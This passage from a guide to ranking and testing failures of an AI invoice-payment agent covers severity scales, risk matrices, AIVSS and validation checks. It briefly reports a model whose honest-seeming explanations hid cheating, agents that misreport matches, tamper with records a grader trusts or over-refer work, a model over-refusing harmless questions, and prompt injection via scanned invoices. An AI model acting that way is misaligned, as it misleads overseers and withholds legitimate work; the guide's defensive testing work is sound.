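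The team therefore has to choose a period over which to add up losses. This makes severity depend partly on detection, because a longer period assumes that the loss goes unnoticed for longer. An imperfect solution is to write one period into the scale, such as a financial quarter, and use it for every slow loss. Otherwise, two ratings could differ only because the raters made different assumptions about how long suppliers would wait before complaining.

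### A harm that the money scale misses

Suppose the agent fails to schedule payment for an approved $2,500 invoice from a small cleaning firm. The company keeps its money, so it has lost nothing on the money scale, but the cleaning firm may be unable to pay its staff that week.

The company can add a column for harm to other people and take the higher of the two ratings:

| Level | Money the company loses | Harm to suppliers and other people |
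|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Under $5,000 | Inconvenience that ends when a clerk corrects the error |
| Marginal | $5,000 to $250,000 | A supplier waits for its money but can still pay its own bills |
| Critical | Over $250,000, up to $5 million | A supplier cannot pay wages on time, or the agent reveals one person's home address or bank details |
| Catastrophic | Over $5 million | A supplier goes out of business, or the agent reveals the whole supplier file |

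The missing payment is now critical. The new column also covers privacy, which would otherwise depend on whether somebody sues.

Putting unpaid wages and a loss of $250,000 in the same row lets people see how the company compares different kinds of harm and argue about it. The company has limited staff and must fix some failures before others, so even if it kept a separate scale for each kind of harm, somebody would still compare them, probably without writing it down. Some people will object that the shared row treats the two harms as interchangeable. The same objection applies to the military standard, which puts a death beside a loss of $10 million. The worksheet should still record which column produced the rating, since a refund may repair one kind of harm and not the other.

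### The MIT AI Incident Tracker

MIT's *Harm Taxonomy* has a much broader scale, covering 13 kinds of harm, each with five levels from negligible to catastrophic. MIT took the first ten, which include physical, financial and privacy harm, from a taxonomy by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. It then added psychological harm, epistemic harm (roughly, damage to what people know or can find out) and child sexual exploitation and abuse.

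MIT uses the scale in its AI Incident Tracker to rate reports from the public AI Incident Database. A language model rates the reports in software that the company Arcola AI built and runs. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) says the tracker uses a model because reading every report by hand becomes impractical as the number grows. The tracker has classified 1,600 incidents, according to MIT's *How is AI harming us?*.

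MIT asks readers to treat the patterns as indicative because reports are voluntary and vary in detail, and some ratings probably differ from those experts would give. The scale rates one incident at a time, so it misses harms that build up over many events, such as job losses. An incident is also rated "negligible" for a type of harm when no harm of that type was reported, so a large number of negligible financial harms doesn't mean that many people lost small sums.

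The number of incidents is a poor guide to the number of people affected. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, searched the same database for cases in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found 12 entries for 2025. Six described one person each, three reported safety tests, and three drew on broader sources, such as a warning from the American Psychological Association. Together the 12 entries represented an estimated 10,014 to 110,025 conversations.

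Mengesha and colleagues also explain that a rise in incidents can come from more reporting, wider use of AI or more harm per use. According to MIT, the share of incidents involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation rose every year from 2021 to 2025. This trend is a reason for the invoice company to take F1 seriously, since F1 is a fraud. Given these possible causes, though, the trend does not show that any one company is more likely to receive a forged message.

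Severity levels should not be averaged. In *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026) point out that the levels give an order and not a distance, so a level 4 is worse than a level 2 but not necessarily twice as bad. They analysed the tracker's data as of June 2026, which covered 1,498 incidents and ten kinds of harm. For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents were at level 1 and only 10 at level 5. The steps on the invoice company's scale are also unequal. The top of the marginal level is 50 times the top of the negligible level, and the next step is a factor of 20.

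A method that respects the order of the severity levels can still mislead. Giudici and colleagues calculated how unevenly incidents were spread over the levels, and suggested that the most uneven kinds of harm may deserve closer attention. Environmental harm was the most uneven, but it also scored lowest on their measure of how far direct harm leans towards the severe end. This suggests that its spread was uneven because nearly every incident was at the bottom of the scale. They caution that high unevenness does not in itself mean greater severity. A simple count of incidents at each level would be easier to interpret.

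### How well raters agree

Vague wording is one reason raters disagree. Under an older scale in the AI Incident Database, also from CSET, an incident was "moderate" if it "materially affected" financial or other interests, or nearly did. Two raters could easily disagree about what "materially" means, and about whether a near miss should get the same rating as actual harm. Of the 99 incidents with an entry for overall severity, 16 were marked "unclear/unknown". MIT later added measurable criteria to the CSET taxonomy.

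People can agree quite well on severity when the levels are clearly defined. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) wrote deliberately poor medical suggestions to see whether AI models would repeat them. Two clinicians independently rated 114 of these suggestions on five levels from the World Health Organization: none, mild, moderate, severe and death. The definitions include things a doctor can check, such as whether the patient would need a longer hospital stay or life-saving treatment.

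The two clinicians chose the same level for 78.1% of the suggestions, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.716. Weighted kappa, which penalises each disagreement by the square of the number of levels between the ratings, was higher, at 0.881, so most disagreements were probably between neighbouring levels. Lopez and colleagues settled each disagreement by taking the more severe rating.

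This is encouraging, but the ratings came from two people with similar training who were judging written suggestions. The hospital teams that analysed the antibiotics gave markedly different ratings, though they also had to imagine the failures themselves. Much of the difficulty may be in agreeing on what would happen, before anyone consults the scale.

The evidence on AI raters is less direct. According to MIT, its classifier agrees with the consensus of human experts about as well as two experts agree with each other, but the article with the supporting data had not yet appeared.

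Comparing an AI with a consensus can make it look better than it is. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) tested AI judges on descriptions of software and found that when humans disagree with each other, merging their labels into one often makes the judges appear to match or surpass them. According to *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026), if an AI and one person disagree, the cause may be the model or its prompt instead of the category, and it takes a second person to tell.

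AI raters may also err in one direction. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), clinicians and four AI judges assessed whether 50 medical answers handled uncertainty appropriately. The stricter independent clinician accepted 52% of the answers, and the AI judges accepted 14 to 32 percentage points more. All four were too lenient by that standard, so adding more judges didn't help. If the same happened with severity, a model would rate failures too low across the whole worksheet, and an agreement figure alone would not show the direction of the error.

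Any trial of a severity scale should include difficult cases. In *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), people scored the behaviour of AI models from 1 to 5. Their scores varied more for borderline cases (standard deviation 1.01) than for clear failures (0.33). An AI judge came within one point of the average human score in 84% of scenarios, but matched the human category (pass, borderline or fail) in only 70%. A one-point difference matters on a severity scale because one level can decide whether a failure gets a thorough test or a quick look.

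The invoice company can run its own trial before it rates the whole worksheet. The clerk and the treasurer separately rate the same rows, including some close to a boundary between levels, and compare their answers. For F4, the clerk might think of one unmatched invoice and choose "negligible", while the treasurer thinks of 200 and chooses "critical". Both have read the scale correctly, so rewriting the levels would not help. The row needs a scenario that states how many invoices go through before somebody notices. If they still disagree with a clear scenario, they should reword the level and use the higher rating in the meantime.

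## Ranking risks when likelihood is uncertain

To decide what to fix first, the company needs to know roughly how often each failure happens, in addition to its severity rating. Its engineers may have to choose between preventing a fraud that might happen once in ten years and a misread scan that turns up every few months. Failure rates are much harder to estimate for an AI agent than for a car part.

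### The risk priority number

FMEA teams have traditionally ranked failures by a risk priority number (RPN). They score each failure from 1 to 10 on severity, occurrence (how often it happens) and detection, then multiply the scores:

RPN = severity × occurrence × detection.

The detection score runs the opposite way from its name, so a 10 means that the existing controls will almost certainly miss the failure. Here are invented scores for the invoice workflow:

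| Failure mode | Severity level | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1: changed bank details | Critical | 8 | 2 | 4 | 64 |
| F2: double payment | Marginal | 4 | 4 | 4 | 64 |
| F3: misread amount | Marginal | 4 | 6 | 4 | 96 |
| F4: match never made | Critical | 7 | 3 | 8 | 168 |

Scores of 7 and 8 are both in the critical level. F1 scores higher than F4, even though its scenario costs less, because the company is unlikely to recover money from a criminal.

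F4 ranks highest, which is reasonable because no control would catch it. The rest of the order is odd. F1, a $400,000 fraud, ties with F2, a $100,000 double payment, most of which suppliers would return. F1 also ranks below F3, which costs $22,500.

These scores are ranks, like finishing places in a race. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) points out that ranks show only which of two things is greater, so adding or multiplying them has no defined meaning. The team could relabel severity 4 as 3, 7 as 9 and 8 as 10 without changing the information in the scale. But the RPNs would become 80 for F1, 48 for F2, 72 for F3 and 216 for F4, and F1 would now rank above both F2 and F3.

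Ties are common too. Ten combinations of scores multiply to 64, including 8, 8, 1 and 1, 8, 8, so a grave failure can have the same RPN as a trivial one. The *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026), which itself used RPNs to analyse proton therapy, acknowledges that a larger RPN does not necessarily mean a higher risk, particularly when severity is high and occurrence is low. F1 has that combination of scores. The report notes that averaging several raters' scores is not justified either.

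Krisper also objects that a lower detection score can greatly reduce the RPN without changing the hazard. If the company added a check for false matches and lowered F4's detection score from 8 to 2, F4's RPN would fall from 168 to 42, the lowest of the four. Some reduction is justified, because a check that catches false matches before payment does reduce the expected loss. But if the team overestimated how well the check works, it would rank a $500,000 failure last.

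### The car industry's Action Priority

In 2019 the Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG) and the German car industry association VDA published an FMEA handbook that replaced the RPN with a lookup table called Action Priority. Teams still score severity, occurrence and detection from 1 to 10, but then look up the combination in the table, which weighs severity first and gives a priority of High, Medium or Low. Teams no longer multiply the scores, so a severe but rare failure doesn't have to get the same rank as a mild but frequent one.

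*An Intelligent Framework for Implementing AIAG–VDA FMEA and Action Priority (AP) Assessment* (Oancea, Ionescu and colleagues, 2026) applies the table to a laser cutting process at a car parts manufacturer. At first, the team rated 4% of the failures High, 29% Medium and 67% Low. After the factory standardised its cutting settings and improved its inspections, the team rated every failure Low. The researchers attribute the change to real improvements in the process, but the percentages come from the team's own ratings, not from counts of defective parts.

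The table doesn't rank failures within a priority, so two-thirds of the laser cutting failures were initially unranked relative to each other. Oancea and colleagues also describe earlier work in which better detection moved failures from High to Low, so an optimistic detection score could still give a severe failure a low priority.

The invoice company would also need its own definitions for the scores. Researchers who applied the handbook to pneumatic and hydraulic systems had to redefine the criteria for severity, occurrence and detection, and paying invoices has even less in common with making cars.

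### Risk matrices

A risk matrix leaves out detection and combines severity with likelihood in a grid. This is the one in the US Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E System Safety* (2012):

| Likelihood | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
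| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

Under the standard, measured rates are generally preferable to verbal descriptions, and "improbable" is treated as less than one in a million. A team has to specify what is being counted, such as invoices. At 20,000 invoices a month, a failure that affects one invoice in a million would happen about once every four years, which many managers would not call improbable.

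If the team can't decide whether F1 is remote, occasional or probable, its rating could be medium, serious or high. *On the assessment of uncertainty in risk diagrams* reviews ways of showing such uncertainty. For F1, the company could draw a bar across all three cells instead of a dot in one, which would at least show managers that the team is unsure of the likelihood.

### Cox's proof and the defence of matrices

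In 2008 the risk analyst Tony Cox proved that risk matrices can put risks in the wrong order. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, explain his counterexample, which needs only a grid of four cells. Suppose severity and frequency both run from 0 to 1, and the matrix divides each into low and high at 0.5. A risk is high if both values are high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise. Now suppose that worse failures are rarer, so that

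frequency = 0.75 − severity.

A failure with a severity of 0.1 has a frequency of 0.65, so the matrix rates it medium. Its actual risk, frequency times severity, is 0.065. A failure with a severity of 0.375 also has a frequency of 0.375, so the matrix rates it low, but its actual risk is about 0.14, more than twice as high. Every medium risk on this line is below 0.125, and every low risk is at or above it. Using the matrix to rank a medium risk against a low one on this line is therefore worse than tossing a coin, because the matrix is always wrong and the coin would be right half the time.

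Krisper retells another of Cox's examples, which uses an older edition of the military standard. One fuel tank leaks an ounce five times an hour, and another leaks 10 pounds once a week. Both leaks would arguably count as frequent, but the first would have negligible severity and a medium risk rating, while the second would be rated high. Yet the first tank loses 52.5 pounds a week. The invoice company can avoid this particular error by adding up slow losses over a fixed period, as its severity scale already requires.

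Ranking errors can occur even if severity and frequency are unrelated, as the blog Eight to Late (2009) explains, but they are more likely when severe failures are rare. Vatanpour and colleagues expect this pattern in many workplaces, because managers have already worked to make the most serious failures rare. F1 to F4 also follow it. F1 scores 8 for severity and 2 for occurrence, F4 scores 7 and 3, F2 scores 4 and 4, and F3 scores 4 and 6.

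Vatanpour and colleagues then tested how much this matters in practice, using 12 infections that blood transfusions can transmit. They took frequencies from Canadian reports covering 1987 to 1996 and assigned severities between 10 and 100,000. The correlation between severity and frequency was −0.81, so the conditions for Cox's problem were met. The matrix still separated the low and medium risks correctly, although some risks in its low category were a thousand times greater than others. The researchers got a clear reversal only by adding invented infections that followed the trend in the data.

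Multiplying severity by a real frequency is legitimate, but the "true" risks in this test also depended on how someone chose the severity numbers. The Epstein–Barr virus, with a severity of 100 and a frequency of 0.9, had a risk of 90. HIV, with a severity of 100,000 and a frequency of one in a million, had a risk of 0.1. Few doctors would conclude that a blood bank should worry 900 times as much about Epstein–Barr as about HIV.

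Defenders of matrices mostly accept Cox's mathematics but argue that they are still useful. Julian Talbot (2018) concedes that matrices have many limitations and can mislead when inexperienced or biased people use them. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* recommends them as a quick way to show senior managers the main issues without swamping them in detail. Vatanpour and colleagues think matrices should inform decisions but not drive them. Cox himself, in a passage quoted by Wolters Kluwer, wrote that matrices can be very useful when severity and likelihood rise together, though he warned that it may be common for one to fall as the other rises. The review *Retrospective on the risk matrix, part II* (2024) concluded that existing evidence suggests matrices are unreliable.

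The defence of matrices is convincing for a first sort. A matrix easily separates a fraud from a wrong postcode, and a busy finance director may need no more than that. The defence is much weaker for choosing between F1 and F3, because one is severe and rare and the other is mild and frequent.

### Why likelihood is hard to estimate for AI

Every method so far needs an estimate of likelihood. Makers of car parts can estimate it from years of records on near-identical parts. The invoice company has few comparable runs, because its agent keeps changing. Suppose a failure affects one invoice in 100,000, and the vendor releases a new model every three months. The company would process 60,000 invoices with each model, so it would have about a 55% chance of not seeing the failure before the next model arrived and it had to start counting again.

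Touzet and colleagues add that laboratory results may not carry over to real use, and that attackers learn. If a company blocks a hundred phishing emails, the sender can use those failures to write the next one. A statistical model that treats attempts as independent draws from the same population will therefore underestimate the chance of an eventual success. The clerk's record of catching forged messages is limited as evidence about F1 for the same reason.

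It is also easy to underestimate how often two failures will occur together when they share a cause. Suppose the agent misreads the amount on one invoice in 1,000 (F3) and reports a match it never made on one in 10,000 (F4). If the two were independent, both would affect the same invoice once in 10 million invoices, or about once in 42 years. But suppose both happen only on poor scans, which make up 1% of invoices. The agent would then misread the amount on 10% of poor scans and report a match it never made on 1%. Even if the failures were independent within that group, both would affect one invoice in 100,000 overall, or one every five months.

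### Ranking by severity first

A team can sort the failures by severity and use likelihood only to break ties. This puts F1 first with a severity of 8 and F4 second with 7. F2 and F3 both score 4, and F3 ranks third because it is more common. The team only has to know which of those two happens more often, and it can learn that from its traces.

This approach suits a company that knows little about its agent, but the company might spend months on a disaster that hardly ever happens while a mild failure costs it money every week. The rule that severity ratings cover only credible outcomes removes the most far-fetched disasters. It doesn't help with F3, which could cost more in a bad year than F1 costs in an average one.

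### Degree of control instead of probability

The Department of Defense takes a different approach to software. Its standard explains that the probability of failure of a single software function is difficult to determine and "cannot be based on historical data", because software is usually specific to one application. Analysts therefore replace probability with the degree of control that the software has. They choose one of five control categories and combine it with the severity level to find a criticality index from 1 to 5, where 1 requires the most work:

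| Control category | What the software can do | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Acts, with no planned way to catch an error in time | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Acts, but independent safeguards have time to step in | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Gives commands that someone or something else must complete, with several independent safeguards | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
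| 4. Influential | Informs decisions, but nobody has to act on it to avoid an accident | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | Controls nothing relevant to safety and gives no such information | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

An index of 1 requires in-depth safety testing and analysis of the requirements, architecture, design and code. An index of 2 requires the same work without the code analysis, and an index of 3 also omits the design analysis. An index of 4 requires only safety testing, and an index of 5 requires nothing further. If a project skips the work for an index of 1, it must record the risk as high, and the manager must decide whether to pay for the work or prepare a formal case for accepting the risk.

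Under the invoice company's own severity levels, F4 gets an index of 1, because it is critical and nothing would catch it. F1 is also critical, but the clerk's telephone call gives the company a chance to step in, so F1 is semi-autonomous and gets a 2. F2 and F3 are marginal and get a 3. The team might disagree about whether the match is an independent check on F3, since the agent carries it out, but a marginal failure gets a 3 in either of the top two categories.

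The company can improve an index by giving the agent less control. If the payment software looked up each match in the purchasing system, F4 would be classed as semi-autonomous and its index would change from 1 to 2. The company wouldn't need to estimate how often the agent invents matches.

The work the standard prescribes suits AI less well. Engineers can analyse the code of the payment software and of the connections between tools, but they can't tell from a model's code when the model will report a false match. According to the standard, its criticality table also "is not an assessment of risk". The company uses the table to decide how much evidence to gather, and must still judge the risk from what it finds.

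The categories are still in use, with local changes. The US Air Force's *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026), a supplement for one of its organisations, labels them A to E instead of 1 to 5, which discourages people from multiplying them as if they were quantities. It also treats serious risks as high.

### Expected loss with ranges

Krisper argues for abandoning matrices and estimating ranges for real quantities, such as dollars and events per year. Touzet and colleagues also favour at least some quantification for AI. Numbers make it easier to compare risks, weigh the cost of a control against its benefit, and check an estimate against later events. A range also shows how uncertain the team is.

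When data are scarce, Touzet and colleagues suggest structured expert judgement. In the Delphi method, for example, each expert gives an estimate anonymously, a facilitator returns a summary with everyone's reasons, and the experts revise their figures over several rounds. The clerk, the treasurer and a security specialist could do this for the invoice workflow. Their invented estimates below cover only losses that get past the existing controls:

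| Failure mode | Times a year | Loss each time | Expected loss per year | Middle estimate | Chance of losing over $250,000 in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.05 to 0.5 | $400,000 | $20,000 to $200,000 | $63,000 | 15% |
| F2 | 0.5 to 2 | $100,000 | $50,000 to $200,000 | $100,000 | 8% |
| F3 | 2 to 8 | $22,500 | $45,000 to $180,000 | $90,000 | 0.1% |
| F4 | 0.1 to 1 | $500,000 | $50,000 to $500,000 | $158,000 | 27% |

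The middle estimate uses the geometric mean of the two frequencies, which suits ranges whose upper end is several times the lower. This gives the order F4, F2, F3, F1, but the ranges overlap so much that the order is far from certain. The team can measure this uncertainty with a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a frequency for each failure thousands of times, based on its range, and compares the results. If each range has a 90% chance of containing the true frequency, and the frequencies follow independent lognormal distributions (bell curves on a logarithmic scale), F4 would cost more than F1 in about 82% of draws, but F2 would do so in only about 71%.

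The last column gives the chance that each failure costs more than $250,000 in a year, the boundary of the critical level, assuming that events occur independently at the middle frequency. A single fraud would exceed that amount, but it would take 12 misread invoices. The fraud, F1, therefore ranks second by this measure, though it ranks last by expected loss. Krisper recommends plotting the chance of exceeding each size of loss, as a loss exceedance curve, and comparing the curve with the losses the organisation is willing to risk.

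Touzet and colleagues warn that quantitative estimates are not automatically more accurate, and that people tend to give precise-looking numbers too much weight. Such estimates are weakest for rare, severe failures, because experience corrects them more slowly than estimates for common ones. In the invoice example, at the middle frequencies, a year without F3 has only a 2% chance, so such a year would be good evidence that the team had overestimated how often F3 happens. A year without F1 has an 85% chance, so it would be very weak evidence about the estimate for F1.

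### How the orders compare

| Method | Order of work |
|---|---|
| RPN | F4, F3, then F1 and F2 tied |
| Severity first | F1, F4, F3, F2 |
| Degree of control | F4, F1, then F2 and F3 tied |
| Expected loss, middle estimate | F4, F2, F3, F1 |
| Chance of losing over $250,000 in a year | F4, F1, F2, F3 |

F4 is first or second in every row, so the company can start with it without first choosing a ranking method. The methods disagree mainly about F1, which ranks low only when the team relies on its estimate of how often forgers succeed, the figure it knows least about. It would be safer to put F1 second. The order of F2 and F3 hardly matters because their expected losses are nearly the same, so the company could reasonably start with whichever is cheaper to fix.

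A company with many more failure modes could combine the methods. It could sort by severity first, use the degree of control to decide how much evidence each failure needs, and keep the ranges for decisions about money, such as whether a $50,000 control is worth buying.

### What AIVSS adds for agents

Security teams use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) to rate technical flaws from 0 to 10, but it was not designed for software that plans its own actions. OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, has therefore developed the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). Huang (2026) announced the current version on 19 March in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*.

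AIVSS starts from the CVSS score and adds an uplift for the agent:

uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (sum of agent factors / 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor.

Assessors score each of the ten agent factors as 0, 0.5 or 1. The factors cover the agent's autonomy, the reach of its tools, its reliance on natural language, its use of context, how much its behaviour varies, how hard its decisions are to trace, its memory, its ability to change identity, its links with other agents, and its ability to modify itself. The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if somebody has shown how to exploit it, and 0.5 if the attack is only theoretical. The mitigation factor ranges from 1 for weak or no safeguards to 0.67 for strong ones that the company has tested.

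Suppose the weakness behind F1 has a CVSS score of 6.0, the agent factors add up to 4, and somebody has demonstrated the attack. The uplift is 4 × 0.4 × 0.97, or about 1.55, which raises the score to 7.6, in the high band. If the clerk's telephone call counts as a partial safeguard, with a factor of 0.83, the score falls to 6.3, in the medium band.

When the uplift is much larger than the CVSS score, OWASP advises companies to restrict the agent's autonomy, tools or memory instead of concentrating on the technical flaw. In one of its examples, a disgruntled employee plants false material in the database used by an AI agent that handles publicity. The flaw scores 5.8 by itself and 8.9 once assessors account for the agent.

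The formula has some of the same problems as the RPN, because it adds and multiplies ratings that are largely ranks. OWASP tells users not to average AIVSS scores and to treat scores within a band as equal. It also calls the 0.67 limit provisional, pending evidence from real deployments. The uplift can push risks of different severity into the same band. In nine of OWASP's worked examples, the CVSS scores are split evenly between medium, high and critical. With the uplift and no credit for safeguards, seven become critical and two high, which gives a security team little help in deciding where to start. OWASP is also developing a decision-tree method for using the severity bands to decide what to fix.

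AIVSS can't rank every failure in the invoice worksheet. F2, F3 and F4 can happen without an attacker or a security flaw, so they have no CVSS score to start from. The company could use AIVSS to compare F1 with other attacks, such as hidden instructions in a scanned invoice, then use another method to rank the highest-scoring attack against F2, F3 and F4.

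## Designing validation checks and pass marks

A validation check measures how often the agent fails, which the company has so far mostly estimated. Each check has an input set (the cases the agent must process), an expected result for each case, a grader that compares the outcome with the expected result, and a pass mark. For F2, the double payment, the input set could be 299 invoices for which the payment software's confirmation arrives late. The expected result is one payment per invoice, the grader counts the payments, and the agent passes if no invoice is paid twice.

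The company should write all of this down before the first run. Once people know that the agent failed 4 cases out of 299, somebody will argue that 4 is close enough, or that two of the cases were unfair. They may be right about the unfair cases, but the company should have looked for those before the test.

### What the final answer leaves out

In *Agentic AI Reliability*, Vudathala (2026) advises testers to verify the state that an agent changed and not to rely on its account of the work, although reading its last message is the quickest way to grade it. Vudathala describes a support agent that handles a complaint about duplicate billing. The agent has to find out whether a known incident affects the account, look up the policy and prepare a remedy for a person to approve. Its last message names the incident and reports a new ticket for the account, but the message would look the same if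 the agent had not looked up the policy, had created two tickets or had created none.

A grader that read only the agent's report would pass every instance of F4, the match never made.

A convincing explanation can also mislead an experienced reader. The blogger peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tested whether Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 would cheat on tasks that offered a tempting shortcut. The grader marked some runs as cheating, but the model's explanations looked so honest that peralice first suspected a bug in the grader. Closer inspection showed that the explanations gave different numbers from the model's code.

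Checking only the end state is not enough either, because an agent can alter a purchase order to match an invoice and then pay the right amount. The grader also needs a few rules about the steps the agent takes, for example that the clerk's call comes before any payment to a new account. These rules should cover only steps whose order matters. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents repeating a task tended to choose the same kinds of action but in varying order, so a check that required one exact sequence would fail many harmless runs.

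### Choosing a grader

| Grader | Good for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed program rules | Anything with a definite answer, such as whether an invoice's lines add up to its total | Misses whatever nobody wrote a rule for |
| Comparison with the system of record | Whether an action really happened, such as a match or a payment | The record may be wrong, especially if the agent can edit it |
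| AI grader | Questions of meaning, such as whether an email misleads a supplier | Makes mistakes of its own, at a rate the company has to measure |
| Human review | Disputed cases, and measuring the AI grader's mistakes | Slow, and less accurate than most people expect |

The system of record is usually the best choice for tool actions, but it can fail badly on F1. Suppose a grader compares the account number on each payment with the supplier's record. If the agent has already put a criminal's account number into the record, the numbers will match and the run will pass, so the grader has to use a copy of the record that the agent could not change.

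Human reviewers make mistakes, even though using them seems the safest choice. For *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), a set of questions that are easy for people but trip up AI models, four people answered each of 315 candidate questions. The typical question took a minute and a half. The people got 248 of the 1,260 answers wrong, about one in five, and a reviewer attributed 244 of those errors to the person rather than the question. Someone checking 200 invoices in an afternoon is unlikely to do much better.

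The expected results also need checking. Kelly and colleagues discarded 115 of 251 groups of questions after an audit for ambiguous wording, wrong answers in the key and similar faults. Rabanser and colleagues used 26 of 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24, and the models scored significantly higher on those 26 than on all 50. A company with a faulty answer key may reject a good agent or spend weeks trying to fix faults that the agent doesn't have.

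### A check for each of the four failures

Here is one invented check for each failure on the worksheet:

| | Input set | Expected result | Grader | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1: changed bank details | 299 different forged requests, some modelled on the red team's successes | The agent refers the request to a clerk, and the account number stays the same | A program compares the supplier's record with a copy saved before the run | No changes |
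| F2: double payment | 299 invoices for which testers delay or drop the payment confirmation | One payment per invoice | A program counts the payments in the payment software | No second payments |
| F3: misread amount | 1,000 poor scans and unusual layouts | The agent records the right amount or sends the invoice to a clerk | A program compares the amount with a key that two people typed separately | At most 3 wrong amounts |
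| F4: match never made | 2,995 invoices, including some with no order, a closed order or an error from the purchasing system | The purchasing system shows every match that the agent reports | A program looks up each reported match | No false reports |

None of these checks needs an AI grader. Only F3 allows any failures, because a single misread amount is rarely expensive. F4 gets ten times as many runs as F1 because it ranks highest and nobody knows what triggers it. Testers know what triggers F1 and F2, so they can put the trigger into every case.

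An agent could pass all four checks by sending everything to a clerk. The company should therefore mix ordinary invoices into the input sets and limit how many of these invoices the agent may refer. If it referred 10% of ordinary invoices, the clerks would receive 2,000 a month. Models are sometimes too cautious in practice. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 refused 1.6% of the harmless questions that Kelly and colleagues asked it.

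The controls need their own tests, separate from the agent's. Testers can try to pay an account that no clerk has confirmed, send two payments with the same reference, and request payment for an unmatched invoice. The payment software must refuse all of these except the first of the two payments. Since this is ordinary software, a few dozen scripted cases can show a good deal about whether the controls work. If the company follows the FDA's approach, it strictly needs scripted cases only for the critical failures, F1 and F4, but those for F2 take so little work that it may as well write them too.

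### How many clean runs are enough

As with a sample of traces, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the failure rate. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. If the true rate were above the bound, a test of this size would have had a more than 95% chance of producing at least one failure.

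| Runs with no failure | 95% upper bound | Failures still possible per month, at 20,000 invoices |
|---|---|---|
| 299 | 1% | 200 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 20 |
| 29,956 | 0.01% | 2 |

If the test finds failures, the 3 rises to about 4.7 for one failure, 6.3 for two and 7.8 for three. The pass mark for F3, at most 3 wrong amounts in 1,000 scans, therefore keeps the bound to about 0.8% of difficult scans or less. If 1% of invoices are that difficult, the company could expect at most one or two such errors a month.

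Passing the test is less reassuring for F4, because an agent with 2,995 clean runs could still report 20 false matches a month, with a face value of $50,000. To show that it reports no more than one false match a year, the company would need about 720,000 clean runs. That is three years of invoices, and the vendor would have replaced the model long before then. For a failure this severe, the company needs both the test and the control on the worksheet, in which the payment software looks up each match.

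Targeted tests need far fewer runs when the trigger is known. Suppose the company receives ten forged requests a year and will accept one successful fraud in ten years. The agent may then miss 1% of forgeries, and 299 clean runs on forged requests would support that. Showing the same thing with randomly chosen ordinary invoices would take about 7.2 million clean runs, or 30 years' worth. The result from the 299 runs depends on how well the test forgeries represent real ones, so the clerk's telephone call stays in place even if the agent passes.

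The formula also requires independent runs. If testers write 30 forgeries and run each ten times, they have 300 runs, but the agent may treat a given forgery the same way every time. In the worst case, they have only 30 independent results, and the bound is about 10% instead of 1%. Writing more forgeries is therefore better than repeating the same ones.

A check can pass an unreliable agent or fail a reliable one by chance. An agent that fails 1% of the time has a 5% chance of passing a check that requires 299 clean runs. If the engineers may reword the prompt and retry up to twice, that chance rises to about 14%, even if the new wording makes no difference. An agent that fails only 0.1% of the time has a 26% chance of failing the same check. The company should set the number of attempts when it sets the pass mark, investigate every failure, and use new cases for any retest.

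### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

Some checks do need an AI grader. Suppose the company wants to know how often the agent's emails promise suppliers something nobody approved, such as an earlier payment date. An AI grader reads the emails and flags 3% of them. To find the true rate, the company needs to know the grader's sensitivity, which is the share of bad emails it flags, and its specificity, which is the share of acceptable emails it passes. People measure both by labelling a sample of emails themselves and comparing their labels with the grader's.

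The grader flags real failures at a rate equal to its sensitivity and acceptable emails at a rate of 1 − specificity, so

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) solves this for the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Epidemiologists use the Rogan-Gladen correction, published in 1978, to estimate how common a condition is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to AI graders. With a measured rate of 3%, a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.98, the estimated true rate is (0.03 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.01 / 0.78, or about 1.3%.

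Out of 10,000 emails, about 128 would be bad. The grader would flag 103 of them and miss about 25. It would also flag 197 of the 9,872 acceptable emails, so nearly two-thirds of its flags would be false alarms.

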